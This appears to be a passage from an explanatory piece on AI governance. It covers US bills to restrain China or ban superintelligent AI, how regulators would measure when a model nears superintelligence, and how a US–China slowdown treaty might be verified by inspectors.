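When Amodei published his outline, Congress was considering bills that do rather different things. He asked Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China, Zvi writes. The proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff would protect developers that share information about threats. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under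 their ban, regulators would not have to choose a pace for AI development, but they would still have to decide when a model was approaching superintelligence. They would need measurements much like the ones OpenAI and Amodei are looking for.

A national law would leave out foreign developers, so a lasting limit would eventually need a treaty. Alberto writes that a slowdown depends on both Trump and Xi Jinping, and in September Trump refused to back one. If they agreed, each government could police its own companies and let foreign inspectors check the results. That would concentrate less power than an international agency able to shut down data centres. But if the inspectors caught one country cheating, the other's main remedy would be to start racing again.
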